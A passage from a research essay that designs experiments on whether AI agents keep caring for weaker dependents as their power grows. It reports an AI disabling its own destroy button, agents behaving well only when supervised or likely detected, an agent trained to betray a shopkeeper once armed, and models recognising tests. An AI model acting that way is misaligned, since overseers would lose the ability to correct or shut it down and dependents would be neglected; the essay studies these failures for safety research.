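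The proposal's second aim fits badly with its first. Bouneffouf and colleagues write that an AI that passes would see the danger of "domesticating" people and avoid it, but nothing in the pass rule ensures this. Moral justification, which they describe as a core component of the test, isn't one of the four scores. They also raise the possibility of certifying AI systems as "Shepherd-compliant", which would be alarming if compliance required a high score for control.

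Their example is a household robot that is rewarded only for how clean, orderly, efficient and safe the home is. It shares the home with a simple cleaning robot that gets stuck, a toy robot that malfunctions, and a simulated pet that sometimes needs charging. It has no rules for how to treat the other three. Freeing the cleaner or nudging the pet to its charger would count as care. Using the toy to block sunlight would be instrumental use, and shutting the pet out of rooms for no reason would be control. Refusing to help when its own battery is low would show self-preservation.

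A robot that cared only about its reward would still free the cleaner, because a stuck cleaner leaves the floor dirty. Charging the pet is a better test of care because it doesn't improve the household scores. Bouneffouf and colleagues propose the Shepherd Test as a concept and report no experiment. They call for simulations that measure coercion, respect for autonomy and long-term welfare, and other researchers have developed ways to measure at least some of these.

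### Helping by widening choices

Most goals are easier to reach from a position with many options. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, therefore rewarded a helper for how much choice another agent, the "leader", had. The helper didn't need to know what the leader wanted. They tried three measures:

- **Discrete choice:** the number of states the leader can reach in n steps.
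- **Entropic choice:** −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each state the leader might be in after n steps.
- **Immediate choice:** the same calculation for the leader's next action only.

With base-2 logarithms, a leader that is equally likely to go to any of four squares has 2 bits of entropic choice. If it goes to one of them 97% of the time and to each of the others 1% of the time, it has only 0.24 bits, although its discrete choice is still four. So entropic choice can be low because somebody has blocked the leader's way or because the leader strongly prefers one square.

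In one world, the leader could reach an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that held a door open, and helpers that looked far enough ahead learned to stand there. In a foraging game that required two agents to collect each apple, a helper rewarded only for how much choice the leader had did about as well as one rewarded for the leader's success. In a game of tag, helpers rewarded for the leader's amount of choice protected the leader from its pursuers better than helpers that shared its reward, perhaps because the amount of choice changed at every step while the leader's reward changed mainly when a pursuer caught it.

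The method failed in a world where the apple lay in a dead end. The leader could reach the apple without help. But a helper that measured choice only one step ahead and gave much weight to later rewards blocked the entrance, because a dead end offers few places to go. This kept the leader in the open, where it had more options but couldn't get the apple. Helpers that measured choice over more steps didn't block the entrance.

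These helpers had almost nothing of their own to gain or lose, so the experiments don't show whether they would make sacrifices for the leader. A designer could give the helper its own task and measure how many points it would give up for each bit of the leader's choice.

### When more choice isn't more freedom

An agent could carry its dependent anywhere on the floor and never let it decide where. The number of squares the dependent reaches would be high, and its own actions would make no difference. Empowerment, in the technical sense, avoids this problem by measuring how strongly an agent's actions affect what happens next:

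empowerment = H(future state) − H(future state, given the agent's actions),

where H is entropy. If four equally likely moves lead to four different squares, empowerment is 2 bits. If all four leave the agent where it is, empowerment is zero.

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) measured empowerment to find out what happens to a bystander when an assistant helps someone else. The assistant moved boxes for a user on a 5-by-5 grid. The researchers counted the bystander as disempowered if it had less empowerment than it would have had with an assistant that acted at random. They tested 100 layouts at each of four levels of capability, with two objectives for the assistant.

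| What the assistant can do | Disempowers the bystander when maximising the user's empowerment | Disempowers the bystander when pursuing the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

More power didn't always mean worse treatment. The assistant that pursued the user's goal, when given the power to freeze the bystander, used it whenever the bystander might get in the way. The other assistant assumed the bystander would move at random when it calculated the user's empowerment, and Yang and colleagues suspect that this removed its reason to freeze anyone. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the assistant never moved it. The measure counts this as disempowerment because an assistant acting at random would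 sometimes have moved the box.

Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the change increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's reward fell, so protecting bystanders may make an assistant less helpful to its user, and somebody has to decide how much weight bystanders get.

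Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, instead measure the goals that a person could actually attain. If C is the discounted probability of attaining a given goal, then with the setting they favour,

power = log₂ Σ C²,

summed over all possible goals. A person who can choose between eight certain outcomes has 3 bits of power. A person with two possible outcomes, decided by a coin toss, has −1 bit. Extra options can even reduce power, because people make mistakes. In one of their models, somebody who chooses fairly reliably has about 2.4 bits of power with 19 options and only 1.5 with 100.

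Heitzig and Potham combine the power of several people in a way that protects the weakest. In a simple case, the total is −log₂ Σ 2^(−power). Two people with 2 bits each then score 1, while one person with 4 bits and another with none score about −0.09, although both pairs average 2 bits. A researcher simulating several dependents could use this formula so that one dependent's freedom to roam doesn't make up for another's confinement in a pen.

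An agent that maximised this kind of power might still behave in ways that look like control. Heitzig and Potham expect it to withhold things people could use to harm themselves, unless it thought harm unlikely. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them coordinate. In their toy model of an AI with a pause button and a destroy button, the AI usually leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because people would permanently lose its help if they pressed it. The more people rely on the AI, the more reason it has to resist being destroyed. To counter this, Heitzig and Potham propose making the AI assume that it might break down at any step, which would give it a reason to leave people able to manage without it.

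A helper can also change what its dependent wants. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes imagines an AI brainwashing him into wanting as many paperclips as possible. He could pursue that goal cleverly and effectively, and he would still look like an agent in charge of his own actions. Max Harms proposes comparing what people want with what they would have wanted if the AI had done nothing, but he acknowledges that this would discourage good advice as well as manipulation. Byrnes suspects that no precise definition separates the two, at least none that would help him design an AI's motives.

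The problem is easier in a simulation, where a researcher can write the dependent's goals into a script that the helper can't alter. If the dependent learns, the researcher can compare it with an identical copy that grew up with a scripted helper. If the copy wanders but the original stays in its pen with the gate open, the helper has changed what the original does, though someone still has to judge whether the change was good for it.

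### Catering and enfeeblement

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has warned of "human enfeeblement", in which people hand over so much work to machines that they forget how to run their own civilisation. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, argues that people could lose something more basic, the capacity for anything to matter to them. Rousse also calls this capacity "care", but it belongs to the person the AI serves. On this view, a good caregiver supports the other person's growing ability to act on their own, and sometimes goes against what that person wants right now. Most current AI systems instead "cater" to people by giving them what they ask for.

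Rousse describes four skills that an overhelpful system could weaken: being struck by something unexpected, putting a vague concern into words, committing oneself without a guarantee, and coordinating with others through requests and promises. A system that drafted every message and always recommended the best option would leave people little practice in any of them. Rousse offers no measurements, but *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well AI assistants support human agency, found that support was low to moderate overall and varied widely between developers. The results also suggested that training assistants to follow instructions may conflict with supporting agency.

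Measuring a dependent's choices only while its helper is present has a serious flaw, because it can miss a loss of independence. Suppose a dependent starts with 3 bits of choice when its helper is away and 3.5 when the helper is there. A year later, it has 1 bit alone and 5 with the helper. An agent rewarded for the dependent's current choices would be rewarded for this change, even though the dependent can now do much less alone. Researchers can detect the decline by regularly removing the helper for a short, safe period and measuring choice and growth again.

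Doing less alone isn't always a loss, since people give up old skills for good reasons. Some dependents will never be able to feed themselves, and it would be unfair to mark down a helper for that. The researcher can instead record whether the helper lets such a dependent make the choices it is able to make, such as which fruit to eat, where to go, and when to be left alone.

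## Running the experiment from equal partners to unequal ones

After building a dependent, choosing a kind of power and deciding what to measure, the researcher runs the experiment in five stages. First, every agent learns how to help. Second, the agents live together as equals. Third, one of them becomes stronger in steps. Fourth, the researcher takes away repayment and observers, one at a time. Finally, the researcher makes the agents equal again.

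The same agents should go through all five stages. Borah began a new game for each distribution of power, and Demir and colleagues trained unequal agents whose advantages stayed fixed. Neither experiment can show how an agent that learned to cooperate with equals behaves when it becomes stronger than them.

### Four arms with equally strong reasons to help

The experiment needs several groups of agents, or arms, that differ only in what an agent gains by helping. In the own-reward arm, an agent gets nothing for helping. Agents in the reciprocity arm have the same reward function, but a partner that receives help returns it one step later. In the approval arm, an agent gets points whenever an observer sees it help. In the coupled arm, the partner's need counts as part of the agent's own, as in the experiments by Yoshida and Man. Agents in every arm can see how hungry their partner is.

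Agents with a stronger reason to help will keep helping for longer as it becomes harder, whatever that reason is. The designer should therefore make the reasons equally strong in every arm at the start. Suppose helping takes 1 point from the helper. In the reciprocity arm, the returned help is worth 2.22 points, or about 2 after discounting by 0.9. An observer's approval is also worth 2 points. In the coupled arm, a meal relieves 3 points of the recipient's need, which the helper weights by two thirds, again giving 2 points. Agents in all three arms would then stop helping if it took more than 2 points from them.

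The table gives the change in an agent's total reward from helping once. With enough learning, an agent should help wherever the number is positive.

| Arm | Equal partners | Wider power gap, price still 1 | Wider gap, no repayment | Wider gap, no observer | Equality restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Reciprocity | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Approval | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
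| Coupled welfare | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

The reciprocity arm works only if its agents give enough weight to future rewards. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can lead self-interested agents to cooperate when they value the future over short-term temptation. With a discount factor of 0.4, agents in the reciprocity arm would value the returned help at only 0.89 points and would refuse to help even their equals.

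The experiment would also benefit from an arm that is expected to fail. When the neural networks of Ashcraft and colleagues didn't discover that they could gain by killing the shopkeeper, the researchers trained them to do it. Four copies of the game rewarded deliveries and never provided the powerful bow. Four others provided it from the start and rewarded only killing the shopkeeper and using the heart machine. In 88% of episodes where the bow arrived partway through, one agent trained this way spared the shopkeeper before it had the bow and attacked him afterwards. A researcher could similarly train an agent to abandon its dependents at a power ratio of 8. If the experiment doesn't detect this behavior, good results in the other arms are little evidence that those agents keep caring for their dependents.

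### Teaching every agent how to help

An agent may let its dependent starve because it has never learned to carry food. Before any social training, the designer can reward agents in every arm of the experiment for taking parcels to a marked square. The agents should practise at every speed and strength they will later have, until they deliver at least 95% of parcels on time.

Parcels are better than meals for this lesson because early lessons can affect whom an agent later helps. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Some agents were then trained on a different object. The researchers placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. The 276 pairs of objects included colours and shapes that the agents had not seen in training.

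Agents still valued features of their first goal after the second stage, even if the second goal didn't have them. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more and learned less about the new one.

Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an agent gives each feature a value. In the simplest case, where all features are equally easy to learn and training runs to completion, each feature of the current goal gains

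(target value − value the agent already gives the goal) ÷ number of features in the goal.

Suppose the target is 1 and an agent first learns to help partners that repay but aren't hungry. It gives "repays" a value of 1 and "hungry" a value of 0. It then lives among partners that are both hungry and able to repay. It already gives them a total value of 1, so it learns nothing more, and it later gives no value to feeding a hungry dependent that can't repay. If it had skipped the first stage, it would have given each feature a value of 0.5. If its first partners had been hungry and unable to repay, it would have given "hungry" a value of 1. In all three cases, the agent would treat hungry equals that can repay in the same way.

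This example probably exaggerates the effect. The evidence comes from mazes, with one run for each training sequence, and a version of the model that ignored the order of the stages predicted behaviour almost as well. But changing the order in some runs is easy and would show whether the order matters.

The researcher also needs to check the skill later, because agents can forget it. If a strong agent stops helping, the researcher can copy it and reward the copy for each meal it delivers. If the copy quickly starts delivering meals, that shows the original was able to help.

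### Training among equals

In the next stage, pairs of equally capable agents live together, and each is sometimes short of food. Training continues until the helping rate stops changing. A hungry partner in this world can usually also return help, so an agent could learn to respond to either the partner's hunger or its ability to return help. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity. Two goals produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere, so watching the agent in training can't show which goal it has learned.

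Exceptions can separate the two goals if there are enough of them. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner of a maze. When few of the training mazes were exceptions, the mouse learned to go to the corner, and it still went there when the cheese was somewhere else. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation. Under ordinary training, exceptions had to make up about 10% of the mazes to prevent it. A harder game with keys and chests also needed about 10%, while 1% was enough in a game where the cheese usually lay on a dish.

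Rare mistakes hardly affect the average reward. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and exceptions make up 1% of episodes, an agent that fails every exception loses at most 0.01 on average. Training often stops while the agent's average reward is still that far below the maximum.

The designer can run versions of the care experiment in which 0%, 1% and 10% of equal partners cannot repay help. At 0%, the later stages test whether the agent extends its help to a kind of partner it has never met. At 10%, the agent is more likely to learn to respond to hunger, but it has already practised part of what the later stages test.

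Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that a training program could also search for the exceptions itself by picking mazes where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible score. This gave the agent more practice where its goal was wrong. When given the exact best possible score, the most flexible version worked well in all three games, even when only one maze in 100,000 was an exception. With a rougher estimate of that score, it did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. The method also needs a reward function that scores the exceptions correctly. When a hungry partner can't repay, coupled welfare does this but the agent's own reward doesn't.

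### Widening the gap, with learning frozen or on

At the end of the equal stage, the researcher saves every agent and randomly chooses which agent in each pair will become strong. The researcher then runs copies of that agent at power ratios of 2, 4, 8 and 16. At each ratio, some copies stop learning and others continue, because the two versions test different things.

Freezing learning keeps the agent's policy fixed, so the experiment tests whether its behaviour carries over to a new situation. All the results on goals that generalise wrongly come from tests of this kind. If learning continues, the agent can discover how helping affects its reward in the new situation, and the experiment shows whether the reward function still supports care. Cooperation that an agent learned only because it was repaid should disappear once repayment ends. A coupled drive keeps rewarding help, provided its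 weight is large enough and the agent still recognises the other's need.

| Learning frozen | Learning on | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Helps | Keeps helping | The behaviour carries over and the reward function supports it, or the agent never tried refusing |
| Helps | Stops | The help was a habit that no longer pays |
| Doesn't help | Starts again | The reward function supports care, but the behaviour didn't carry over |
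| Doesn't help | Still doesn't | Helping costs too much, or the agent no longer recognises need or never tries to help |

The difference also matters for real AI, because some systems stop learning before people use them, like the frozen agent, while others continue to learn from their work. An agent with a frozen network can still change its behaviour within an episode if it has a memory that carries information from step to step, as Yoshida and Man's agents did. The researcher can clear this memory before the test, or run the test with and without clearing it.

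The pseudonymous forum writer ozb suggests an agent with a "conscience" that learns its values in a simulation and then stays fixed, and a separate "brain" that keeps learning and pursues the goals the conscience sets. This would protect the values from new incentives. But the conscience could still misjudge situations that weren't in the simulation, and a brain that kept improving would probably encounter many of them.

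The experiment also needs one version in which the agent always gives up 1 point to make a delivery and another in which it gives up more as its power grows. For the second version, suppose a delivery takes one step and the agent would otherwise earn 1 point per step for each unit of its power ratio. At a ratio of 16, it gives up 16 points per delivery. Agents in the reciprocity, approval and coupled arms would all stop helping above a ratio of 2, so the designer couldn't tell them apart in this version. A coupled agent would need a weight above 5⅓ to keep helping at a ratio of 16. To keep the loss at 1 point in the first version, the designer can let the strong agent go on earning during deliveries and deduct 1 point for each one.

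*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan et al., 2026) studies a similar problem in the prisoner's dilemma. In its example, two players get −1 point each if both cooperate and −2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator −3. In one earlier method, agents reward each other with tokens of a fixed value. To sustain cooperation in this example, a token must be worth at least 1 point. If all payoffs become ten times as large, the dilemma is the same, but the token must be worth at least 10.

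Altmann and colleagues instead calculate the incentive from the difference between the agents' rewards, so it grows with the payoffs. In the simplest case, when one agent exploits another, the method in effect swaps their payoffs. Their proof covers changes that affect everyone's rewards alike, but a power gap raises only one agent's rewards, so the strong agent could be penalized for being richer even when it had exploited nobody.

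Agents learn partly by trying actions at random, and the amount of this exploration can distort the results. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied how much agents explored and how strongly the payoffs favoured defection, with 30 runs for each combination. Agents that explored little kept cooperating even when defection brought higher rewards, while those that explored a lot cooperated less, especially when the payoffs strongly favoured defection. Too little exploration could therefore make selfish agents look caring, and too much could make agents seem to have stopped caring because they gained power. The researcher can measure the second effect by letting a copy of each agent keep learning among equals for the same length of time.

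The reciprocity arm can also show how long the experiment should run. If its agents take 5,000 episodes without repayment to stop helping, then agents in the coupled arm could still be helping out of habit after 5,000 episodes. Running the coupled arm several times as long would give much better evidence that habit isn't the reason.

### Taking away repayment and observers

The researcher next runs every combination of repayment or no repayment with an observer or no observer, ideally at a ratio of 1 as well as at the larger ones. Agents in the reciprocity arm should stop helping an equal that no longer repays. If they do, the loss of repayment is enough to explain why they also stop helping the weak. If help falls only when the agent is both strong and unobserved, the researcher has found an effect that neither change would have revealed alone.

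A dependent usually sees who feeds it, so it may still be watching the agent after the observer is removed. In an unobserved trial, the agent can instead leave food in a hatch that opens later and gives no sign of who left it. Earlier training has to include the hatch, since otherwise an agent might fail to help only because it doesn't know how the hatch works.

An agent may need experience of being alone before it behaves differently when alone. Ashcraft and colleagues trained agents in a small world where a supervisor, present in about half of the episodes, punished them for taking a shortcut. The agents learned to take the long way whenever the supervisor was there and the shortcut whenever it was not. If the supervisor had always been there, the agents would have had no reason to learn that its presence mattered, and might have behaved well when tested without it with their learning frozen.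 In the care experiment, observers should therefore come and go while the partners are equal. This doesn't address more capable agents that behave well because they recognise a test.

### Restoring equality

Finally, the strong agent loses its advantage, its partner can repay help again, and observers return. Agents in the reciprocity and approval arms should start helping again. A coupled agent that stopped because helping required giving up more should resume once it requires less. If it doesn't, even after a few forced deliveries, it may no longer recognise when its partner is hungry.

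The speed at which help returns also indicates how much of what the agent learned among equals has survived. If it resumes helping after 50 episodes and a new agent needs 500 to learn to help, much of that learning has survived. Experimenters should reset the partner's memory to its state at the end of the equal stage. Otherwise the partner may remember being neglected and refuse to cooperate, which would make the formerly strong agent seem permanently changed.

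The agent also mustn't be able to expect equality to return. Suppose it is stronger for 1,000 steps, and a partner it has treated well will afterwards earn it 1 point per step. With a discount factor of 0.999, that future partnership is worth about 368 points at the start of the 1,000 steps. Feeding a dependent every 33 steps until equality returns would lower the agent's reward by only about 19 points in present value, so a completely selfish agent would do it. With a discount factor of 0.99, the future partnership is worth less than a hundredth of a point. An agent that learns only from experience can't expect equality to return the first time, but it may learn to if the researcher repeats the cycle.

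ozb proposes using this expectation on purpose. An agent would be the smartest around for a while, until a smarter one arrived and treated it as it had treated those below it. In a further variation, agents would be "reincarnated" without knowing how intelligent they would be in their next life. This might well produce good treatment of the weak, but partly as a kind of insurance, and an AI that was confident nobody stronger would ever arrive would have no use for insurance. Researchers could test for this by training some copies in a world where the strongest agent always stays strongest. ozb also names a key danger, that good treatment of other agents might not carry over to people.

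### How many runs it takes

Two runs of the same program can end very differently, because chance affects what each agent tries and meets. A random seed is the number that fixes these chance events, so researchers usually repeat an experiment with many seeds. Suppose the researcher wants to detect a fall in the helping rate from 0.9 to 0.7, and the rate has a standard deviation of 0.2 between seeds. For two separate groups of runs, the number needed in each is about

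n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2/0.2)² ≈ 15.7, or 16 seeds per arm.

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no real difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting a fall of this size. The exact t-test calculation, which allows for uncertainty in the standard deviation, gives 17.

Results from far fewer seeds can be badly misleading. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) compared two identical learning programs on a simulated running robot, with five seeds for each, and found a statistically significant difference (p = 0.031).

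The standard deviation is also hard to know in advance. If it is 0.3, the experiment needs 36 seeds per arm, and with 16 it has only a 47% chance of detecting the fall. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests estimating the standard deviation from a small pilot, such as one with 10 seeds. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20, because small pilots tend to underestimate it. In one of their examples, a bad underestimate from a pilot of five seeds would lead a researcher to choose 7 seeds when 17 were needed.

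Yoshida and Man's results suggest that survival time can vary widely between runs. They ran each condition 20 times. For coupled helpers that could also see their partners' expressions, the 95% confidence interval extended 499 steps either side of the average survival time, which implies a standard deviation of nearly 1,100 steps between runs. Coupling had such a large effect that 20 runs were more than enough to show it. Showing that seeing expressions added to that effect would take nearly 90 runs per condition, if the true difference is as large as the one they measured.

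The care experiment compares the coupled arm with each of the other three, which gives three chances of a false alarm. Dividing the 5% significance level by three corrects for this and raises the requirement to 21 seeds per arm. The requirement is higher still if each agent either always helps or never does. In that case, a fall in the average from 0.9 to 0.7 means that the share of helpful agents has dropped from 90% to 70%, and detecting that takes about 59 seeds per arm. Plotting every run separately shows whether the agents split this way. Recording thousands of meals in one run doesn't reduce the number of seeds needed, because they all come from the same agent.

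Copying the trained agents keeps the work manageable because each agent is trained only once. The researcher trains 84 agents among equals, with 21 seeds in each of four arms. Copies of each agent are then tested at five power ratios, including 1. At each ratio, the tests cover all four combinations of repayment and observers, with learning on and off. That makes 40 tests per agent and 3,360 in all. Copies of the same agent share its history, so they still count as one seed.

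Showing that care survives takes more seeds than showing that it declines. If an experiment with 16 seeds per arm finds no fall in care at all, the true fall could still be as large as about 0.14. To rule out a fall of more than 0.05, the researcher would need about 123 seeds per arm. Finding no significant decline in a small experiment is therefore weak evidence that power made no difference.

### Why passing says little about larger gaps

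Running thousands of seeds doesn't show how an agent behaves at power ratios that nobody tested. Suppose an agent cares for its dependent only to avoid the penalty for neglect. Neglect would gain it 1 point, the penalty if it is caught is 20 points, and the chance of being caught is 1 divided by the power ratio. The expected penalty is at least 1 point up to a ratio of 20, so the agent cares for its dependent up to that ratio and neglects it above that.

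| Power ratio | Chance of detection | Expected penalty | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 10 | Helps |
| 4 | 25% | 5 | Helps |
| 8 | 12.5% | 2.5 | Helps |
| 16 | 6.25% | 1.25 | Helps |
| 32 | 3.1% | 0.63 | Neglects the dependent |

A researcher who tested ratios of 2, 4, 8 and 16 would see perfect behaviour every time. The helping rate wouldn't start to fall, so there would be no sign that the agent was about to change. A coupled agent that gave up the same amount to help at every ratio would produce exactly the same results.

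Testing a wider range helps only partly. A ratio of 32 would expose this agent, and simulations can often go much higher. But if the penalty were 2,000 points, the agent would behave well up to a ratio of 2,000, and some larger gap always remains untested. If people expect AI to become vastly more capable than they are, they can't rely on having tested a gap that large.

At each ratio, the researcher can increase the gain from neglect until the agent gives in, which is more informative than counting how often it helps. The fearful agent resists gains of up to 10 points at a ratio of 2, then 5, 2.5 and 1.25 points at ratios of 4, 8 and 16. The limit halves each time power doubles, so it should reach 1 point at a ratio of 20. A coupled agent from the matched arms would resist gains of up to 2 points at every ratio. The prediction could be wrong if detection or the agent's motives worked differently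 at larger gaps, but the researcher would at least see the decline before the agent did any harm.

Unobserved trials can expose the fearful agent even at a ratio of 2, because its expected penalty in them is zero. This works only if the agent knows that nobody can detect it, or has enough time to find out. If it wrongly believes someone may be watching, it will pass this test as well.

Researchers can also predict behaviour from an agent's training. Brown and Young fitted their model to agents with one stage of training, and it successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two. A similar model might predict which agents would stop helping at larger gaps, although nobody has tried this with social drives.

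Researchers could also look inside the network. Brown and Young cite work by Ulisse Mini and colleagues (2023), who found circuits in a maze-solving network that help determine what it pursues. In the care experiment, researchers could look for the parts of a network that represent the dependent's hunger and the risk of detection, and alter each one. If the agent stops helping when the represented risk is lowered, it was probably acting out of fear, whereas if it stops when the represented hunger is lowered, it was probably responding to need. This could reveal a fearful agent before it becomes strong enough to misbehave. But a network may work differently in situations far from its training, so a circuit that controls helping at a ratio of 16 might not control it at 1,000.

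## Language-model agents in charge of weaker ones

The agents in the five-stage experiment learn everything inside the simulation, from reward functions that the designer wrote. A language model, the kind of neural network behind a chatbot, has learned from an enormous amount of human text before the experiment begins. Its developer has also trained it to follow instructions, complete tasks and refuse harmful requests. Any concern it has for others comes from this training, so a researcher can't look up the weight it puts on a dependent's welfare, or set that weight to zero to create a selfish control.

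Language models are trained on human text full of moral advice, so a model can describe the right action even if it would not take it. Its training data probably also includes descriptions of AI safety tests, so it may be able to predict what the researcher hopes to see. Its network normally stays fixed while it acts, so most experiments with language models resemble the frozen-learning trials of the earlier procedure.

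A basic test could put one model, the coordinator, in charge of a project with 100 units of computing time. A weaker model needs 5 of them to keep running and has nothing to contribute. The more units the coordinator keeps, the better it does at its own task, and the researcher can adjust how much better. Writing the prompt that describes the coordinator's situation is the hard part, because a single sentence about what it should want can decide the result. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025), a study of whether models protect themselves at people's expense, told every agent that its primary goal was to survive by maintaining its personal power, so an agent that harmed someone may only have been following instructions.

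### Agents with written morals

*Why Are We Moral?* deliberately uses this in its simulated prehistoric society. Every agent's instructions tell it to value survival and reproduction, and give it one of four moral types. Self-focused agents care only about themselves, so they have children but don't look after them. Kin-focused agents care for relatives and treat everyone else as a means to an end. Reciprocal agents care for those who show similar concern for others, and universal agents care for everybody. Children inherit their parents' type.

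Each run began with two agents of each type. The table shows the number of runs in which each type still had living members after 80 steps.

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Self-focused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of food, visible types | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

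When food was plentiful, kin-focused families accepted help from universal agents and spent the surplus on their own children. When agents could not see each other's types, universal agents did best. The researchers think this is because universal agents had no need to judge whom to trust, and nobody could mistake their help for something else. They also conclude that selection strongly disfavours selfishness. The table supports this only weakly, since self-focused agents survived as often as reciprocal ones when food was plentiful, and did slightly better than kin-focused ones in two other settings. With four runs per setting, even a difference between four survivals and two could easily be due to chance.

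Some of these agents made large sacrifices. One kin-focused parent kept giving health points to its children until it could no longer recover. In a separate game about sharing within a family, kin-focused parents sometimes gave away nearly everything they had, while self-focused parents kept it. But the agents were following instructions about what to care about, so these results show that a language model can play a devoted parent, not how it would treat a dependent without an assigned character.

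Moral instructions are still useful in a test of care because they can provide controls that a language model otherwise lacks. A coordinator instructed to follow universal morals shows whether the model can find and carry out the helpful action. One given self-focused morals shows whether helping brings the coordinator some hidden benefit. The researcher can compare both with a coordinator that has no moral instructions.

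### Unequal rewards and burdens

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions*, studied how unequal treatment affects a model's willingness to help. They published the final version as *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents Under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2026). They gave 104 agents the age, income, personality and other traits of imaginary people. Each agent then rated, on a seven-point scale, how willing it was to help in ways such as donating, volunteering or sharing information.

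The researchers next tested how two kinds of inequality affected GPT-4o and DeepSeek-v3. When only some agents received recognition for the same good deeds, willingness scores fell by 25% to 32%. When the same deed was harder for some agents than for others, scores fell by 19% to 23%.

The effect also spread between agents when Zhou and colleagues linked them in a network and gave a fifth of them unfair burdens. In each of 30 rounds, a tenth of the links became active, letting the agents they connected see each other's latest answers. By the tenth round most agents judged the system less fair, and willingness fell even among agents whose own burdens had not changed.

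These scores are statements of intent, and no agent had to give anything up to make them. The averages also don't show whether the favoured agents became less kind to the others, which is the main question in a test of care. The result does point to a problem in designing such a test, because a strong agent that looks after a dependent carries the whole burden. If the prompt makes that burden look unfair, the model may help less because it resents the arrangement, or because it is imitating a person who would. A designer can check for this by repeating the test with the burden described in neutral terms.

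In another of their experiments, refusing an unfair outcome did reduce an agent's own payoff. One player divided $30 with another, and the agent could accept the split and receive $10, or give up part of the $10 to wipe out the first player's share. People punished less often as the price of punishing rose, and GPT models behaved fairly similarly. DeepSeek-v3 punished unfair splits almost regardless of the price, and a small Qwen model rarely punished at all.

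Differences between models can be as large as the effect a researcher is looking for. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) sorts models into two types. Some, including o3-mini, acted in their own interest by default but became much more altruistic when they could read social norms on a message board. Others, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, served the group even when this left them worse off. Neither pattern guarantees care for a dependent. Models of the first type may give care only when others are watching, and those of the second might abandon someone who contributes nothing to the group's total.

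### Authority over other agents

Companies already put some models in charge of others. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes orchestrators, which assign work to subagents and manage them, and predicts that models may come to interact mostly with other agents. If models can fare well or badly, now or in the future, it could matter a great deal to them whether they care about one another.

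Orchestrators would be convenient subjects for a test of care because they have real power over subagents. Borah's experiment with kings is the closest so far, but the kings' partners ran on the same model and didn't depend on them to stay alive. A better test would give an orchestrator more resources than it needs and pair it with a subagent that can't keep running without some of them. Bouneffouf and colleagues' household robot scenario would also be easy to run with a language model.

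The researcher then has to separate neglect from desperation. *Human Values Matter* (2026), a study of communities of language-model agents, usefully classifies an attack as power-seeking if the agent already has plenty and as self-preservation if it attacks for the minimum it needs to survive. The study also records flattery of powerful or wealthy agents. A subagent could flatter its orchestrator in return for care, so at least some of the dependents should be unable to talk.

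### Which minds a model recognises

A model may also neglect someone because it doesn't attribute a mind to them. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) asked three small models to rate, from 0 to 10, how far people, animals, machines and other things have mental qualities. The models gave animals an average of 4.04, while 500 Americans gave them an average of 6.25.

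The researchers then removed the pattern of internal activity that leads the models to refuse harmful requests. This approximates a model without safety training. The rating for animals rose to 5.59, and the models' rating of their own minds rose from 2.17 to 4.77. Their rating for people didn't change significantly, and the models remained just as good at working out what people think. Kim and colleagues conclude that training meant to stop chatbots from claiming consciousness also makes them underrate the minds of animals.

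This is evidence about beliefs, and a model could believe that animals have minds without caring about them. The models date from 2024, and removing the refusal pattern may do more than undo safety training. But beliefs about minds probably affect whom a model helps. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Lucius Caviola and others in which language models had to give scarce medicine to either a person or a chimpanzee. The models gave more weight than people did to the patients' mental abilities, and they favoured the chimpanzee when it was more able. An AI that ranked everyone by mental ability would give people less priority as AI systems surpassed them, even if it remained as caring as before.

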